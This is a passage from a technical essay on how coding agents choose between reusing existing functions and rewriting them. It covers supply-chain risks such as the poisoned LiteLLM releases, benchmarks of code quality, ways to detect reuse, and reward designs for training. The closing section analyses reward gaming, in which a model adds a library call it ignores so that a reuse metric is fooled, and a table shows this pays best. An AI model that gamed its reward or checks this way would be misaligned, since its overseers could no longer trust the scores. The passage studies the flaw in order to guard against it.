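Some easier measures also guard against a poisoned release. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of every package, so that a new release doesn't enter the project unnoticed. It also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. PyPI carried each of the two malicious versions of LiteLLM for less than three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have kept out both.

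A cooldown can also delay security fixes, though Dependabot and a similar tool, Renovate, bypass it by default for security updates. If everyone waited three days, fewer users would find malware early by accident, as the FutureSearch researcher did, and PyPI would rely more on the researchers who scan new releases.

A project with a lock file and a cooldown gets much of the protection that a rewrite would give it, and still gets the maintainers' future fixes. Rewriting protects better against malware that goes unnoticed for weeks, but only if the project removes the package completely. If an agent rewrites one LiteLLM function while the project, or another of its dependencies, still installs LiteLLM, the project has a new function to maintain and is just as exposed to the next poisoned release.

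### Where the argument stops

The supply-chain argument applies to packages that a project could do without. It gives little reason to rewrite a standard-library function, since the project already trusts whoever supplies the language. An attacker who could tamper with Python could also affect any code the agent wrote in Python. People who distrust dependencies tend to accept this. Coding Horror's *Dependency Avoidance* recommends pausing before adding anything to Microsoft's .NET Framework, but treats the framework as the foundation. Zerodep is likewise built entirely on Python's standard library.

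Reusing a function from the repository also adds no supplier, but it can still be the wrong function. LiteLLM had this problem in an incident unrelated to the attacks. In August 2026, its developers started passing records of failed model calls through an existing function that hides passwords and keys. LiteLLM says the function was correct for its original inputs, but these records contained a reference back to the list that held them, so copying them roughly doubled their size with every retry. When a customer's model provider and database failed together, one process grew to 61 GB and the customer's service went down.

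### A rule for choosing

These considerations suggest asking five questions in order:

1. Where is the function? If the standard library, the operating system or the repository has a suitable one, call it. A package that the project already installs is the next choice.
2. Can an attacker influence the input, or does the function protect something? If so, prefer a well-maintained package to new code, however short the new code would be.
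3. How often does the package receive security fixes? A steady stream usually means that the problem is hard, and a private version would need its own equivalents. Repeated fixes for the same mistake are a reason to look for a different package.
4. How big would the private version be? If the input is harmless and a reviewer could check every branch in one sitting, write it and compare it with the package on generated inputs.
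5. Is the package any good? If it is abandoned or badly made and there is no alternative, a private version may be necessary even for sensitive work. It then needs tests with hostile input and a person responsible for fixing it.

Ding and Stevens's own guide is similar in some ways. It favours replacement when the interface is narrow and stable and developers can test against the original. But it doesn't mention hostile input, which makes the biggest difference in two of these four cases:

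| Task | Existing function | Size of a rewrite | Hostile input | Security fixes | Need for a new package | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-pad a string | Standard library | A line or two | Seldom matters | Almost none | None | `rjust()` |
| Parse a URL | Standard library | Hundreds of lines | Often | Recurring | Rare | `urlsplit()` |
| Compare secret tokens | Standard library | About five lines | Yes | Rare | None | `hmac.compare_digest()` |
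| Format a date as the project does | Repository | A few lines | Seldom matters | Rare | None | The project's formatter |

Left-padding adds characters to the front of a string, so that `7` becomes `007`. In 2016, a tiny JavaScript package for this, `left-pad`, broke the builds of projects that depended on it when its developer removed it from the public registry. JavaScript had no built-in function for left-padding at the time, so writing a few lines of code would have been the right choice. JavaScript now has `padStart()` and Python has `rjust()`, so there is no good reason to use a package or rewrite the function in either language.

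With URLs, a rewrite may look just as easy. Suppose a program should send visitors only to `example.com`:

```python
from urllib.parse import urlsplit

url = "https://example.com@evil.test/login"

url.startswith("https://example.com")      # True
urlsplit(url).hostname == "example.com"    # False
```

Everything between the slashes and the `@` is a user name, so this address leads to `evil.test`. The text comparison misses this, but the standard parser handles it correctly. Python's parser has had flaws too, including one that let an address starting with a blank character bypass some blocklists. Its developers fixed that flaw in 2023, and programs that called the parser got the fix by upgrading Python. If another part of the program will open the address, the check should use that part's parser to avoid the kind of mismatch that vinext had.

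A function's size is a poor guide by itself, as comparing secret tokens shows. An ordinary comparison with `==` can stop at the first character that differs, so a guess with more correct characters at the start may take slightly longer to reject. A token of 32 hexadecimal characters has $16^{32}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible values. An attacker who could measure the delay perfectly could work out the token one character at a time, in at most $16 \times 32 = 512$ guesses. Real networks are noisy, so each guess would take many measurements, but the total could still be manageable.

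`hmac.compare_digest()` compares two tokens without stopping at the first difference. An agent could try to do the same with a loop of about five lines, and both versions would pass every test of whether two tokens match. But to review the loop, someone would have to judge how long Python takes to run each step, which is much harder than checking the result.

The main reason to reuse the date formatter is consistency. If a project shows dates as `5 Dec 2026` in the user's time zone, a second formatter might use the server's time zone and show the wrong day near midnight. If the existing function has that bug, the agent should fix it there so that every page gets the fix. But a formatter meant for human readers is wrong for timestamps that another program will process. The standard `isoformat()` suits those better, and calling it is still reuse.

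## How to measure appropriate reuse

An agent handles reuse well if it calls existing functions where they fit and writes its own code where they don't. Most coding benchmarks don't measure this, because they only check whether the submitted code passes the tests, and code that duplicates an existing function can pass them too.

### Passing tests and getting merged

SWE-bench Verified, the most cited test of coding agents, consists of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. According to Kadam, the leading system had correctly fixed 97% of the issues by September 2026, but a project's maintainers also care how a fix is written.

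*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that roughly half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers of three of these projects review 296 pull requests by agents and 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose fixes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time therefore scores 50%. The agents scored 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests before this correction, and 24 points lower after it.

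The maintainers' reasons included bugs, changes that broke other parts of the project, and poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's standards. METR didn't count unnecessary rewrites separately, so the study shows that tests miss things maintainers care about, but not how often the problem was a failure to reuse code. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is over a year old, and each agent had one attempt with no feedback. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

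BigCodeBench is closer to the subject because many of its 1,140 Python tasks depend on libraries. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 813 of the reference solutions use external libraries, while the other 327 need only Python's standard library. The tasks cover areas such as networking and cryptography, so a model needs to know how to call many functions correctly.

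BigCodeBench ranks models by the share of tasks they solve on the first attempt. A model loses no points for rewriting an existing function, as long as the code works, or for importing a library the task didn't need. Many task descriptions also name a library used in the solution. To see which libraries models choose for themselves, Twist and colleagues removed those tasks. Only 525 remained, so at least 288 of the 813 had named one.

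### Why counting calls doesn't work

Giving a point for every library call would reward models for calling libraries they don't need. When Twist and colleagues gave those 525 tasks to eight models, the models used NumPy in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. The prompt told the models to use some external library, which made unnecessary imports more likely, but the models' preferences were similar when the researchers softened this instruction. Using NumPy may also have been justified in a few of these answers.

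Some older benchmarks for repository code count calls to the right functions but don't penalize unsuitable calls. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) measures how often models call the functions supplied in the prompt. *EvoCodeBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures the share of the reference solution's repository functions that the model's code also calls. In the best setting for GPT-4, the model called 68% of these functions, but only 21% of its programs passed the tests.

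### Recall and precision

A better test would include tasks where an existing function fits and tasks where it doesn't. Somebody has to decide which is which before the agent starts, for instance with the five questions from the previous section. Suppose a test has 100 tasks with these results:

| | Agent calls the function | Agent writes its own code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function fits | 45 | 15 | 60 |
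| Function doesn't fit | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Recall is the share of suitable functions that the agent called, and precision is the share of its calls that were suitable:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{45}{60} = 75\% \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{45}{45 + 10} \approx 82\%$$

Ma and colleagues call this recall the "reuse rate" and use "recall" for how often an agent reads the functions. RepoReuse has no equivalent of precision, because all its targets are functions that the reference solution calls.

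The test should report precision and recall separately, because agents that behave very differently can have similar combined scores. The usual combined score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two. The agent above has an F1 score of 78%. An agent that calls the existing function in every task, without any judgement, has 100% recall and 60% precision, which gives an F1 score of 75%.

Precision also depends on the mix of tasks. The agent called an unsuitable function in 10 of the 40 tasks (25%) where no existing function fit. Suppose that in everyday work an existing function fits in only 100 of 1,000 tasks. At the same rates, the agent would make 75 suitable calls and 225 unsuitable ones, so its precision would fall to 25%. Predicting the agent's behavior in another project therefore requires both its precision and its error rate on tasks where no existing function fits.

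An agent sometimes calls the wrong function when another one fits, as pip's developers did with `commonprefix()`. This should lower both scores, because the agent missed a suitable function and made an unsuitable call.

### Detecting reuse in the code

All of these numbers assume that somebody can tell whether the agent reused the function, which is harder than it sounds. Here is a third version of the upload-folder check:

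```python
def allowed_discarded(name):
    path = (UPLOADS / name).resolve()
    path.is_relative_to(UPLOADS)
    return str(path).startswith("/srv/uploads")
```

It calls the right library function, throws the answer away and then uses the faulty text comparison. Four common ways to detect reuse would give different results:

| Method | What it examines | Result for this function |
|---|---|---|
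| Call-graph matching | Which functions the code calls | Reuse |
| Code embeddings | How similar the code is to existing functions | About the same with or without the useless line |
| Behavioural comparison | Outputs on hidden inputs | Wrong answer for `uploads_old`, no verdict on reuse |
| Model judge | The code, and any instructions for judging it | No reuse, if the model notices the unused answer |

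Call-graph matching, the method in RepoReuse, looks for a call to the target, but many functions share a name. Li and colleagues give `close` as an example and tell such functions apart by labelling each with its file and class. In Python, it may also be unclear which `close()` a line refers to until the program runs. *Effective and Efficient Context Retrieval via Partial Dependency Graph* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to work out the calls instead. The system found every call for 93% of the functions checked, but the researchers checked only about 60. Even a perfect call graph would count a call as reuse if the code discarded its result.

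Embeddings, the vectors that Huang and colleagues used on crewAI, are better suited to finding rewrites. But the rewritten upload check and the library check differ by only half a line, so their vectors are probably close, even though only one calls the library function and only one is safe. Embeddings are also hard to use for built-in functions. Python's `sum()` is written in C, so a Python rewrite would have to match C code or the function's documentation.

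Comparing behaviour on hidden inputs is the most direct way to find security flaws, but it can't distinguish a call to an existing function from a rewrite that works. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Introducing FrontierCode*, from a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The task was to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the standard error stream. The output is identical today, but if someone later redirects `LOG_WARNING()` to a file, these warnings will be split between the file and the error stream. The solution failed because the project's maintainer had made proper use of the function a condition for passing.

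FrontierCode checks many such conditions with a model judge. To make the conditions hard to cheat, each task's author first tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then tries a valid but unusual one to see if it fails unfairly. Judges can also be inconsistent, so for another benchmark, Senior SWE-bench, Snorkel AI (2026) averages the scores of two models from different companies. The pair gives more consistent scores than a single judge when it grades the same code again, and its scores are about 4% lower, but both judges could still miss the same rewrite.

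Kadam notes that model judges are biased by length, which is a particular problem here because a rewrite is usually longer than a call. Judges may also struggle when the existing function is in another file. In *RepoReasoner* (2026), the best model reconstructed the full chain of calls across files in only 18.6% of cases, though the paper tested older models such as DeepSeek-R1, and newer ones are probably better at this.

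A fifth method would handle the discarded call correctly. It replaces the library function with a version that accepts every path, then requests `../../etc/passwd` from the program. A program that relies on the function would now allow access, while `allowed_discarded()` would still deny it because its result comes from the text comparison.

A function call can protect a program even when the program ignores the return value. Python's `relative_to()`, for example, raises an error if the path is outside the folder. Replacing the function reveals this protection, because without the error the forbidden path gets through. Looking for calls whose return value goes unused would be simpler, but it would sometimes miss this protection.

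### SlopCodeBench

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known benchmark that scores code quality alongside correctness. It has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new requirement and has to extend the program it wrote earlier. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python code, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes and finally three more languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of the first version will have a lot to rewrite. The problem descriptions specify only the program's external behavior, and the agent can't see the tests.

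The paper first appeared in March 2026. Its current version covers 15 models, none of which solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). This strict score includes the tests from all earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1% of checkpoints, and all the core tests, which cover behaviour the description explicitly states, at 66.8%.

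Orlanski and colleagues measure quality in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are either duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{|\text{wasteful lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines}}$$

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is packed into a few complicated functions. Each function $f$ gets a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity $CC$ (roughly the number of decisions in it, plus one) and its number of lines $L$:

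$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{L(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Say a program has ten functions of nine lines, each with a complexity of 3, and one function of 36 lines with a complexity of 15. Each small function has a mass of $3 \times \sqrt{9} = 9$, or 90 in total, and the large one has a mass of $15 \times \sqrt{36} = 90$. Erosion is therefore $90 / 180$, or 50%.

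The researchers calculated the same measures for 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference in averages is large, and only 18 of the repositories were more verbose than the average agent program. The growth rates are harder to compare because each agent step adds a whole new feature to a small program, while the human figures come from up to 30 commits picked at random from a project's history.

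Orlanski and colleagues also tried two prompts on three GPT models. One listed wasteful habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan first. With the list, GPT-5.5's verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21 and its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. But its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, or 11 fewer checkpoints. Across the three models, the strict score fell by an average of 2.4 points with the list and 3.6 points with the plan, and costs rose by 12%. In most cases, the code started out cleaner but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. The drop in correctness may be exaggerated, because the figures without these prompts come from each model's best run.

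Scores have risen only a little since then. GPT-6 Astra has the best strict score on the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, at 16.33%, or 32 checkpoints. Its verbosity was 0.158, below the human average of 0.19, so not every model still writes more verbose code than humans do. Its erosion was 0.559, still well above the human figure. The leaderboard doesn't list the prompt used for each run, and three of its GPT-5.4 entries match the results for the paper's three prompts, so some of the improvement could come from the prompts.

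SlopCodeBench measures reuse only indirectly. One of its patterns flags hand-written code for finding the larger or smaller of two numbers, where `min()` or `max()` would do, so it catches a few rewrites of built-in functions. But the agent starts with an empty folder, so there are no pre-existing repository functions to find, and nobody has listed the library functions that suit each task. A neat ten-line rewrite of a security function may not affect either of the benchmark's scores.

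### A test for standard and system functions

None of these benchmarks shows whether an agent will call a standard function that protects a program when nobody has mentioned it. A suitable test could use pairs of tasks, where a function fits one task and only looks as if it fits the other. Here are four possible pairs in Python:

| Task where the function fits | Function | Hidden check | Similar task where it doesn't fit |
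|---|---|---|---|
| Keep uploads inside a folder | `is_relative_to()` | A sibling folder with a similar name | Filter names in an online store where `.` and `..` are ordinary text |
| Create a password-reset code | `secrets.token_urlsafe()` | Reset the ordinary random generator to the same seed twice and see if the code repeats | Draw a random sample that others can reproduce |
| Check a secret token | `hmac.compare_digest()` | Replace the function and see if the result changes | Compare two public names, one of them `Zoë` |
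| Find an installed program | `shutil.which()` | A folder with the program's name comes first in the search path | List every installed copy |

The third pair shows why both halves are useful. `compare_digest()` is the right choice for secrets, but in ordinary text it accepts only unaccented characters, so if an agent uses it for every comparison, its code will crash on `Zoë`. To cover system functions, the test could include C programs that need `realpath()`. On Linux, a tester can replace such functions by loading a substitute library before the program starts.

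The task description should state the required behaviour without naming the existing function. This behaviour should be one part of a larger job, such as adding profile pictures to a website, because asking directly for "a function that checks paths" encourages the agent to write one. The agent should be able to read the documentation, and the installed Python version must include the function.

The hidden tests should exercise the finished feature and not depend on internal names. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests looked for a function with a particular name that a correct solution didn't need, so many valid solutions failed. Tests copied from pull requests are prone to this, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, because they were written to check one specific change.

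Several experienced developers should decide independently whether the function fits each task, and the test should include only tasks on which they agree. One person's opinion isn't enough, because METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged. The developers should also list acceptable alternatives, such as `os.path.commonpath()` instead of `is_relative_to()` for the upload folder.

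A scorer could first run the program on the hidden inputs, then check whether it calls any function on the list, and finally replace that function to see whether the program depends on it. A model judge would be needed only for unclear cases, and a person would check a sample of its decisions.

If an agent doesn't call the function, evaluators could ask the same model in a separate session which standard function suits the job. A correct answer would suggest that the model had learned the function but didn't use it. Testing both old and recently added functions would also help, since models may not have learned the recent ones.

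The 100 tasks in the earlier example would be too few to compare similar agents. With 60 suitable tasks, a recall of 75% has a margin of error of about

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{60}} \approx 11 \text{ points}$$

With 300 suitable tasks, the margin of error falls to about five percentage points. Running each task several times would also show how consistent an agent is, but it can't replace more tasks.

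If an agent calls the function in some runs of a task and rewrites it in others, the hidden inputs can also show how often each approach fails. Comparing runs of the same task controls for difficulty, since agents may write their own code mainly when the task is hard. If rewrites failed no more often than library calls, the security argument for reuse would rest mostly on easier review and future fixes.

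## How to train and instruct models to reuse code

The easiest way to change an agent's habits is to give it instructions. At the start of a session, the harness gives the model a system prompt, which contains general instructions from the harness's developer. Many harnesses also load a context file, usually `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, where a project's developers explain how to work in the repository. Either could include an instruction to look for an existing function before writing a new one. If instructions aren't enough, developers can train the model differently or add checks to the build process.

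### What instructions achieve

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The old prompt had firm rules, such as to write no comments by default and to create no planning documents unless the user asked for them. These rules sometimes didn't suit the task and could contradict the user's requests. The new prompt tells Claude to "write code that reads like the surrounding code" in its comments, naming and idiom.

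None of the old or new wording that Anthropic quotes tells Claude to look for existing functions. Claude has to read some of the surrounding code to match it, so it may find a useful function that way, but rewriting that function in the codebase's style also follows the instruction. The post even suggests giving Claude a function from another codebase to port, which is a deliberate rewrite.

Anthropic saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after the cut, but it doesn't describe them. If they mainly test whether the code works, they wouldn't detect a change in reuse. The post is good evidence that Anthropic worried about unnecessary comments and documents and about conflicting rules, but it provides little evidence of which instructions make a model reuse code.

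The evidence on context files is better. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written a context file. Each model attempted the tasks without the file, with the developers' file, and with a file that the agent had generated. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average and the generated files lowered it by 2%, but both differences could be chance. The generated files also raised costs by 23%.

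Eight of the 12 developers' files included an overview of the codebase, but agents took about as many steps to reach a file that the real fix had changed as they did without the files. They did follow specific instructions. When a context file mentioned `uv`, a tool for installing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Part of this gap exists because the projects that mention `uv` are the ones that use it. But agents also used such project-specific tools more with the context file than without it on the same tasks.

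Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, likewise found no clear effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex solved 59% without and 57% with. The sample was small, at 15 tasks for one agent and 17 for the other, and Khatri estimated by simulation that a study of this size would miss even a 30-point difference more than 40% of the time. One warning did seem to change how Claude Code worked. In a repository whose file said that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes, it ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, though this result comes from only a few tasks.

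Khatri also looked at attempts that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill, not facts about the repository. In one case, the agent retried after a failure when it should have refreshed a login token before it expired, a mistake that context files wouldn't normally address.

Neither study counted calls to existing functions, so neither shows whether context files affect reuse. They could affect reuse without affecting correctness, since in RepoReuse a list of interfaces changed reuse a great deal but barely changed pass rates. The results for `uv` and the slow test suite suggest that instructions should be specific. "Use `is_within_directory()` for every path that comes from an archive" will probably increase reuse more than "reuse existing code where possible".

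General requests for quality have worked poorly. Kadam tested an instruction to write good code on four models. All four produced code with more maintainability problems per thousand lines, while complexity and a model judge's ratings barely changed. The anti-slop prompt in SlopCodeBench produced cleaner code, but that code passed fewer checkpoints.

### Teaching a model an unfamiliar library

Telling a model to use a library can't help much if the model calls it wrongly. *To See is Not to Master* tested this with two Python libraries that first appeared in 2024, too recently for the chosen models to know them well. They were `ndonnx`, which works with arrays of numbers and has 179 functions, and `numba-cuda`, which runs Python code on graphics processors and has 725.

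Researchers first gave each model the documentation for exactly the functions that a task required, so it did not have to search for them. On the `numba-cuda` tasks, this raised the share solved at the first attempt from 8.1% to 13.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 30.0% to 39.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. One typical failure involved `ndonnx.multiply()`, which needs at least one input in the library's own array format. The model had the documentation for both the multiplication and the conversion, but it passed in a plain array, which caused an error.

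The obvious remedy is to train on examples of the library in use, but a private library has few. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to invent 200 from the `ndonnx` documentation. About 46% failed with obvious errors when run, and 74% used fewer than four of the library's functions, so they were much simpler than real work. The method that the paper proposes, PriCoder, deals with both problems:

1. It picks one to five functions from the library and asks the model to write a programming task and a solution around them. Functions with few examples so far get a better chance. If $c$ accepted examples already use a function, its weight in the draw is $1/(c+1)^{0.7}$, so a function with nine examples has about a fifth of the weight of one with none.
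2. It takes two or three finished examples and asks the model to combine them into a harder task. It does this twice as often as it starts from single functions.
3. It checks every new example before anything else can build on it. The code must be valid Python, it must pass at least three tests that the model writes for it, and a model judge must find the task realistic and the solution correct.
4. It trains the model on what is left. The researchers made 20,000 examples for `ndonnx` and 6,000 for `numba-cuda`, and each model learned from examples it had written itself.

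Across three small models, this raised success rates by 13.5 to 31.7 percentage points. These are averages for the same models before and after training, and with the right documentation instead:

| Measure | Library | No help | Documentation | PriCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions that the code calls | `ndonnx` | 21.1% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| Required functions that the code calls | `numba-cuda` | 26.1% | 52.6% | 55.7% |
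| Calls to functions that don't exist | `ndonnx` | 26.3% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Calls to functions that don't exist | `numba-cuda` | 8.3% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

The first measure is close to a reuse rate, so this is some of the best evidence that training can increase reuse. The results in the documentation column would be harder to achieve in practice, because somebody has to find the right pages. Three retrieval methods found at most 23% of the functions that a task needed.

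Retrieval also made models use the library where it didn't belong. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's success rate on a standard set of ordinary programming problems fell from 85% to between 53% and 59%, depending on the method, when it was also given `numba-cuda` pages picked by a retrieval system. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B was asked to check whether all the keys of a dictionary were in lower case or all in upper case, and it wrote code for a graphics processor. After PriCoder training, Qwen still solved 84% of these problems. In the terms of the previous section, training raised recall with little loss of precision, while retrieval greatly reduced precision.

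These models have seven or eight billion parameters and are much less capable than current ones. They also wrote each answer in a single attempt, whereas an agent would see the error from `ndonnx.multiply()` and could add the missing conversion. All the tasks required the library, so they tested whether models can use it, not whether they would choose it over writing their own code. Models already know Python's standard library well, so the larger problem there is probably whether they choose to use it.

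### Training agents to search

To reuse a function inside a repository, an agent first has to find it. Kadam cites an older study in which GPT-3.5, when given no code retrieved from the repository, reused none of the repository's functions and wrote redundant new ones. *CODESCOUT* (Sutawika, Soni and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to make small models better at searching. Its agent has only a terminal, and its only task is to read a bug report and name the places in the code that need changing.

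Training tasks of this kind are easy to collect because the answer is in the project's history. The researchers took 39,000 issues from 128 repositories and recorded which files, modules and functions the real fix had changed. The agent searches for four to six turns, then submits its own three lists. The reward adds up the F1 scores of the three lists:

$$r = F_1^{\text{files}} + F_1^{\text{modules}} + F_1^{\text{functions}}$$

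Suppose the fix changed one file, one module and two functions. The agent names the right file and a wrong one (precision 1/2, recall 1), the right module, and one of the two functions (precision 1, recall 1/2). Its reward is $0.67 + 1 + 0.67 = 2.33$ out of 3. Naming every function in the repository would give perfect recall but almost no precision, so the reward doesn't encourage long lists.

The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, scored close to zero before training. After learning to imitate a larger trained model and then training with reinforcement learning, it reached a function-level F1 of 28% on SWE-bench Verified. The 14-billion-parameter version reached 40%, compared with 34% for an earlier 32-billion-parameter search agent. Sutawika and colleagues present this as narrowing the gap with closed models such as Claude Sonnet. The 40% is close to the 44% that Claude Sonnet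 4.5 scored in another team's search harness, but well below the 62% that Sonnet 4.5 scored in the same terminal-only harness when reminded to submit an answer. Without the reminder, Sonnet 4.5 scored under 1% because it hardly ever submitted anything.

In early training runs, the 14-billion-parameter model kept searching until it ran out of turns, and its reward collapsed, so the researchers added a bonus for finishing on the last permitted turn. Developers who reward an agent for searching more may have to watch for the same problem.

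Training for reuse would require an answer list of the existing functions that a good solution calls, rather than the places that a fix changes. The rest of the method could stay the same. RepoReuse already generates such lists automatically. Assigning credit to individual search actions, as *A^2Agent* (2026) does, could refine the method further. A single reward at the end penalizes a search that found the right function if the attempt later fails for another reason.

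Better search wouldn't solve everything, since agents in RepoReuse sometimes rewrote functions that they had already read.

### Penalising large edits

Another approach is to penalise unnecessary code directly. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, developed a reward of this kind for bug repair, called EA-GRPO. It measures the size of an edit as the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original program. A failed repair gets 0. A repair that passes its tests gets

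$$r_i = 1 - \beta\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{D_i - \bar{D}}{s_D}\right)$$

where $D_i$ is the size of the edit, $\bar{D}$ and $s_D$ are the average and standard deviation among the passing repairs in the group, and $\beta$ sets how much size matters. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An edit of average size therefore loses half of $\beta$, and one that is a standard deviation above average loses 73% of it.

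The penalty applies only when enough of the group's attempts pass, because a model that can't yet fix the bug might otherwise learn to make tiny changes that don't work. This table gives results for a seven-billion-parameter model on Python and Verilog, a language for designing circuits. A repair is minimal if it passes and changes no more than the reference fix does.

| Condition | Python repairs that pass | Minimal Python repairs | Verilog repairs that pass | Minimal Verilog repairs |
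|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Prompt asking for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Trained on tests only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Trained with EA-GRPO | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

The one-sentence prompt had little effect on this model but more on larger ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash's share of minimal repairs in Python rose from 45% to 64%. GPT-4's share in Verilog rose from 2% to 22%, but its overall pass rate there fell from 70% to 56%. An instruction can therefore change how much a model rewrites, but Ke and colleagues got much larger and more reliable effects from training.

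When Zhan and colleagues tried EA-GRPO on newer models, the average edit again fell to under four lines, but correctness sometimes fell too. The 4B model's pass rate was 53.3%, compared with 55.1% after training on tests alone, and the 9B model's was 59.3%, compared with 63.9%. The 27B model's pass rate was a percentage point higher. Zhan and colleagues attribute the losses to a weak link between edit size and correctness, which makes size a poor training target.

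Edit size is also a poor measure of reuse, because switching to a library call can be a large edit, and a new feature has no original program to compare with. The useful part of EA-GRPO here is that it puts correctness first and uses the second criterion only to rank attempts that work.

### A reward for reuse

Here is a reward with the same structure that targets reuse directly:

$$r = \text{pass} \times (1 - 0.2d)$$

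"Pass" is 1 if the code passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't, and $d$ is the share of suitable existing functions that the agent rewrote. The upload-folder task has one suitable function, so a passing attempt scores 1 if it calls that function ($d = 0$) and 0.8 if it rewrites it ($d = 1$).

With a reward based only on tests, the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass. This reward also distinguishes reuse from rewriting among passing attempts. If four passing attempts reuse the function and four rewrite it, the average reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so each reuse attempt has an advantage of $(1 - 0.9)/0.1 = +1$ and each rewrite has $-1$.

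The harder case was the invented model whose own code passes 95% of the time and whose library calls pass 85% of the time. These are the same five common results as before:

| Reuse attempts that pass | Rewrites that pass | How often | Reuse advantage, tests only | Reuse advantage, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 42.5% | 0 | +1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 30.0% | −0.38 | −0.08 |
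| 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 9.0% | +0.38 | +0.63 |
| 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 7.9% | −0.58 | −0.39 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 6.3% | 0 | +0.19 |

When each result is weighted by how often it occurs, the tests-only reward slightly favours rewriting, while the new reward clearly favours reuse. Most of the change comes from the first row.

Whether that is desirable depends on the 0.2. Reuse earns more reward on average than rewriting if its pass rate is more than 80% of the pass rate for rewriting. For this model the threshold is $0.8 \times 95\% = 76\%$, so the reward would favor reuse even at a fairly large loss of reliability. The loss may be temporary, since the model gets more practice with the library, but this isn't guaranteed.

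Reducing the penalty doesn't always reduce its effect. If the penalty were 0.02, four of the eight passing attempts would score 1 and the other four 0.98, with an average of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The advantages would still be +1 and −1. Zhan and colleagues point out this effect and avoid it by standardising the two parts of their reward separately before adding them. They give the tests enough weight that a passing attempt keeps a larger advantage than a failing one.

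They also tried multiplying the test result by the precision of the edit, which is the published reward most similar to the one above. The 4B model then passed 52.6% of the tasks, compared with 55.1% with tests alone, and the share of its edited lines that were necessary rose from 30% to 63%. That suggests this kind of reward can change a habit with only a small loss of correctness, though the experiment covered debugging, not reuse. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) similarly gives less reward to code that passes its tests but triggers serious warnings from Bandit, a security scanner for Python.

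### Calls for show and empty files

The weak point of the reuse reward is the measurement of $d$. If the training system uses call-graph matching, the model can write its own check and add a library call whose answer it ignores, as in `allowed_discarded()`. With the pass rates from the example, the average rewards are:

| Behaviour | Pass rate | Reward when it passes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
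| Rewrite the function | 95% | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Call the function and use the result | 85% | 1 | 0.85 |
| Rewrite the function and add a call for show | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |

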